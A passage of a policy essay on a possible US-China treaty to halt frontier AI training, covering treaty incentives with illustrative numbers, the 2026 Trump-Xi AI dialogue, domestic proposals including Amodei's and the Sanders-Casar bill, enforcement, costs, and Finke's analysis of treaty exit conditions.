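States also find it hard to keep a rule that they might break by accident. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both avoided bombing cities, until German bombers flew off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. A government is unlikely to start a months-long training run by mistake, but a company might start one without telling its government, and the other country might not believe that the government didn't know.

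Lamberth and Scharre think it can be easier to ban a weapon before armed forces depend on it, which is a reason to act early. No army depends on superintelligence yet, though several already use the models that would lead to it.

### Why the leader has less reason to sign

A country that expects to win a race gives up more by stopping than one that expects a tie. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning the AI race is worth 100 to a country and losing is worth 20, while a treaty that stops both is worth 60 to each. A race may also end in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing.

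If the two countries are equally likely to win, each expects 60 units from a race without a catastrophe (half of 100 plus half of 20), so even a small risk of catastrophe makes the treaty the better choice. A country with a 90 percent chance of winning expects 92 units, so it prefers the treaty only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above 35 percent. Its rival expects 28 units and would sign even if there were no risk.

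Unequal terms can make up some of the difference. If the treaty is worth 75 units to the leader and 45 to the follower, the leader will sign once it estimates the risk at more than about 18 percent, and the follower still does better than in a race. Japan accepted such terms in 1922, when it settled for 60 percent of the American tonnage. An AI treaty could let the United States keep more chips than China. But a follower that expects to catch up will rate its own chances above 10 percent and resist terms that keep it in second place.

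A government may also overestimate how long its lead will last. The United States was ahead in MIRVs in 1972, and that year's interim agreement did not limit them. Three years later, a House committee gave Soviet MIRVs as its main military reason for closing Safeguard.

The American lead in AI is shorter than the time it can take to negotiate an arms control treaty. The ABM Treaty took two and a half years. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models and methods. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead.

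A short lead could still be decisive if AI speeds up AI research. WPXI also reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. If that acceleration continues, six months will be worth more each year. Trump evidently thinks the race will have a winner. "Whoever wins SI wins," he said on 20 November, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). (SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI in general.)

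Some analysts think the United States could slow down without a treaty. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that Chinese laboratories depend so much on following American ones that they would slow down too. Suppose access to new American models is worth six months of progress to China. If American companies then held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. This delay would not slow the work inside American laboratories. Restrictions on computing or automated research would slow it, but ChinaTalk expects that the United States would then lose much of its lead, though probably not all of it.

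In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees about how much time is necessary, arguing that making superintelligence safe will take a slowdown of many years. No plausible American lead is that long, so he thinks an international agreement is likely necessary. He wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and to resume as slowly as it safely can if negotiations fail.

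ChinaTalk's estimates and Lifland's conclusion are compatible. The United States might be able to stop alone if safety research needs another year, but China would have to stop as well if it needs ten. Nobody knows which is closer, so a government that prefers not to negotiate can always choose the shorter estimate.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September 2026. Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Officials were more cooperative in private. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue.

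The White House published the results the following night. The two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the announcement left unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other.

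In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States wanted to prevent misunderstandings with China and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. Exchanging testing methods could make a later treaty easier to write, since the parties would need common measurements, but it does not commit either country to stop anything.

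Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI, and not to let AI act on its own in major military actions. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi said that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

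The two accounts do not conflict, but only the American one mentions military decisions. Even a written version would restrict how armed forces use AI, not what anyone may develop. It would also need to define a "major" action. VOA quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, as saying that the Chinese army wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its enemies. He worries that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on whatever the machine recommends, even though a human would still be involved, at least formally.

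On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, a change from his earlier argument that regulation would help China win. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when negotiators would write them. Trump had told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". According to VOA, he also called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements".

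| Date in 2026 | Commitment | Written record | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September | Dialogue and incident channel | White House fact sheet | None |
| 19 November | Humans involved in military decisions | None from the talks | None |
| 19 November | Greater cooperation on AI | Chinese account of the meeting | None stated |
| 20 November | "Joint guardrails" | None yet | Unknown |

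China's calls for human control don't amount to an offer to slow down. Beijing's most urgent concern seems to be US limits on chip exports. A new US rule restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), and the Chinese account of the talks did not mention chips. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says China needs to stop the spiral of export controls.

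Chips would therefore be an obvious thing to trade for limits on training, but many Americans who want coordination on safety would refuse. Amodei wants Washington to work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted by the state-run newspaper Global Times, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly and keep its technological advantage. Bessent said much the same to CNBC, that "We must stay ahead" and that the military understanding had nothing to do with the competition, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times report on a reposting site.

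Trump and Xi may meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) reports that local experts think AI may be a major topic. But *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026) reports that Washington has been trimming the agenda and that 34 countries plan to attend. A limit on AI training would be a surprising result from a two-day meeting with no published draft.

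The incident channel could still lead to further agreements. Lamberth and Scharre observe that arms control agreements often build on earlier ones. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, less than seven weeks before they signed the test ban. But the hotline probably didn't produce the test ban. Both followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had frightened both governments, and no AI incident has yet frightened Trump and Xi in the same way.

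### The argument inside the United States

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026). Sanders compared merely slowing down to easing off the gas pedal while heading for a cliff.

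The bill would impose in the United States much of what a treaty would require, without waiting for China. The main objection is that an American pause would give Chinese companies time to catch up. Supporters can cite ChinaTalk's argument that those companies would slow down too, or Lifland's argument that a pause would make an American offer to negotiate more believable. Trump could still veto the bill, and Congress cannot make a president negotiate a treaty.

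Amodei's position falls between the Sanders-Casar bill and the administration's position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. But he thinks development is now too fast. He proposes a law with risk assessments, mandatory testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a rule that ties further progress to safety.

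Some of these would give the government considerable power. WPXI reports that the law would block the training of models that reached certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. The speed limit might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

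Amodei's critics doubt both his plan and his company, Anthropic. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposals would still let progress accelerate dramatically. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project argued that regulators can't approve models one by one, because nobody knows how to predict how dangerous a model will be. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with much of the essay but said that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei says he will make the new legislation one of his top priorities, so Anthropic's lobbying over the next year will be better evidence of its commitment than the essay.

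OpenAI's leaders published a statement a few hours after Amodei did. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. This proposal assumes somebody will build one, which the Sanders-Casar bill and the treaty drafts would forbid.

### Who would order the work to stop

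If a president signed a treaty, he could order a stop to the government's own training runs without waiting for the Senate, as Laird stopped construction in Montana the day after the ABM Treaty was signed. Congress could later make the order harder to reverse by refusing to fund the work, as it did at Grand Forks. The main resistance would come from the agencies that lost their projects. Frudd reports that Defense chief Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Its officers would have good reason to argue that their work fell outside the treaty.

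Stopping companies would take more steps. The government would need legal power to forbid a training run for years, which would probably require Congress to pass a law with penalties and an agency to enforce it. Amodei's proposals would put some of this in place even without a treaty. If a regulator could already block unsafe training runs, it could also block those prohibited by a treaty once Congress added the treaty's limit to the regulator's rules.

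Until then, a president would have to rely on existing powers, such as those the Commerce Department used in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend its most capable models. A company that depends on American data centers, banks and customers can hardly defy a government order.

But the suspension affected one company and lasted less than a month, so it did not show whether the government could keep every American company from training new models for ten years. Customers and investors who put up with a few weeks' interruption might fight a permanent one in court and in Congress. Outsiders also notice at once when a public product disappears, while a company can more easily hide a training run.

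Anthropic's delay illustrates how much research can continue during a stop. UA.News reports that the company postponed its main training run but not its smaller experiments, which Amodei admits will make up for some of the lost time. A treaty that stopped only large runs would also let companies and government laboratories continue smaller experiments.

China's leaders would face fewer formal obstacles. Xi commands the armed forces through the Communist Party, and Chinese courts and the legislature would be unlikely to resist him. He could therefore quickly stop or restart a company's work or a military project, without a legislative vote or lawsuit that would alert foreigners to a restart.

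### How much money is at stake

Orion cost about $10 million over seven years, or very roughly $100 million in today's money. Safeguard cost more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars, perhaps $45 billion today. Anthropic raised nearly twice that amount, $81 billion, in its initial public offering on 19 November, the largest on record.

The equipment is worth much more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or some $31,000 a chip. At that price, the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted would cost about $630 billion, 14 times as much as Safeguard. The real figure could be much higher or lower because chip prices vary widely, and this estimate leaves out buildings and power.

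Heavy spending on a weapon does not by itself rule out a treaty. The United States scrapped new battleships on which it had spent more than $330 million, a huge amount in 1922. The more important difference is that frontier models bring in revenue, while battleships and interceptors only cost their owners money. The naval treaty appealed to finance ministers because it cut spending, and Congress closed Safeguard partly to save its running costs. Investors, by contrast, have paid for the next frontier models in advance. Frudd reports that Trump told Fox News he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

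A treaty that let companies keep selling existing models would destroy less of that value, and the companies would save the cost of training new ones. Some voters might also welcome it. KJZZ reports that voters from both parties opposed unlimited construction of data centers in the November midterm elections. But they mostly complained about noise, pollution and other local effects, so a government could satisfy them by building the data centers elsewhere.

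### How a treaty would let countries out

Governments deciding whether to sign will want to know how the treaty ends. Lennart Finke examined this in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper for a July workshop in Seoul. He assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to limit the computing power used to train AI models, and that some weaker countries have stayed outside the agreement. He also assumes that no member can switch off another's chips, so members comply mainly to protect their reputations.

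Finke reviewed earlier treaties on arms and the environment, including the ABM Treaty and the Washington Naval Treaty. None of them lists conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly explain how a single country can leave. An AI treaty also needs conditions for ending, because most of its supporters want to resume AI development once it is safe.

Finke judges possible conditions for raising the limit by four standards, ranked by importance. First, a condition should be accurate, meaning that it is met only when the risk has really fallen, even if companies work hard to satisfy it on paper. Second, it should leave countries enough control over their own affairs that they will join and stay. Third, everyone should be able to tell whether it has been met. Fourth, it helps if earlier treaties have used something similar.

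Every simple condition for ending an AI treaty has drawbacks. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies could spend the final years preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the risk more accurately, but governments might disagree with it. One government might worry most about unemployment and another about losing control of AI, and neither would want to let scientists decide.

Finke therefore recommends combining a treaty that runs for a fixed period with a new organization, set up at the start, that would use that time to work out when development could safely resume. A country could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Governments could sign before they had agreed on what counts as safe, which is probably the only way they could sign soon. But the plan would postpone the argument over safety until companies and armed forces had waited for years, and the United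 States and China would first have to agree on who ran the organization.

Finke suggests requiring four months' notice for withdrawal, compared with six under the ABM Treaty. He imagines a country outside the treaty that obtains enough chips for a forbidden training run and begins to build a data center. The fastest that anyone has built a frontier data center so far is about four months. With a longer notice period, that country could finish before the treaty's members were free to respond.

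The short notice period creates a risk among members. If the United States gave notice, China would have only four months to prepare before American companies could legally resume, and vice versa. The limit in Finke's example covers training but not construction, so a member could finish its data centers before giving notice. A longer notice period would give its rivals more warning but leave all members more exposed to a country outside the treaty.

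Finke also assumes that the negotiating governments fear AI about as much as their predecessors feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He cites a report that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three or more. A leader who thought AI that dangerous might accept foreign inspectors and a smaller lead. Trump's public remarks suggest that he puts the risk much lower, and Xi has given no figure.
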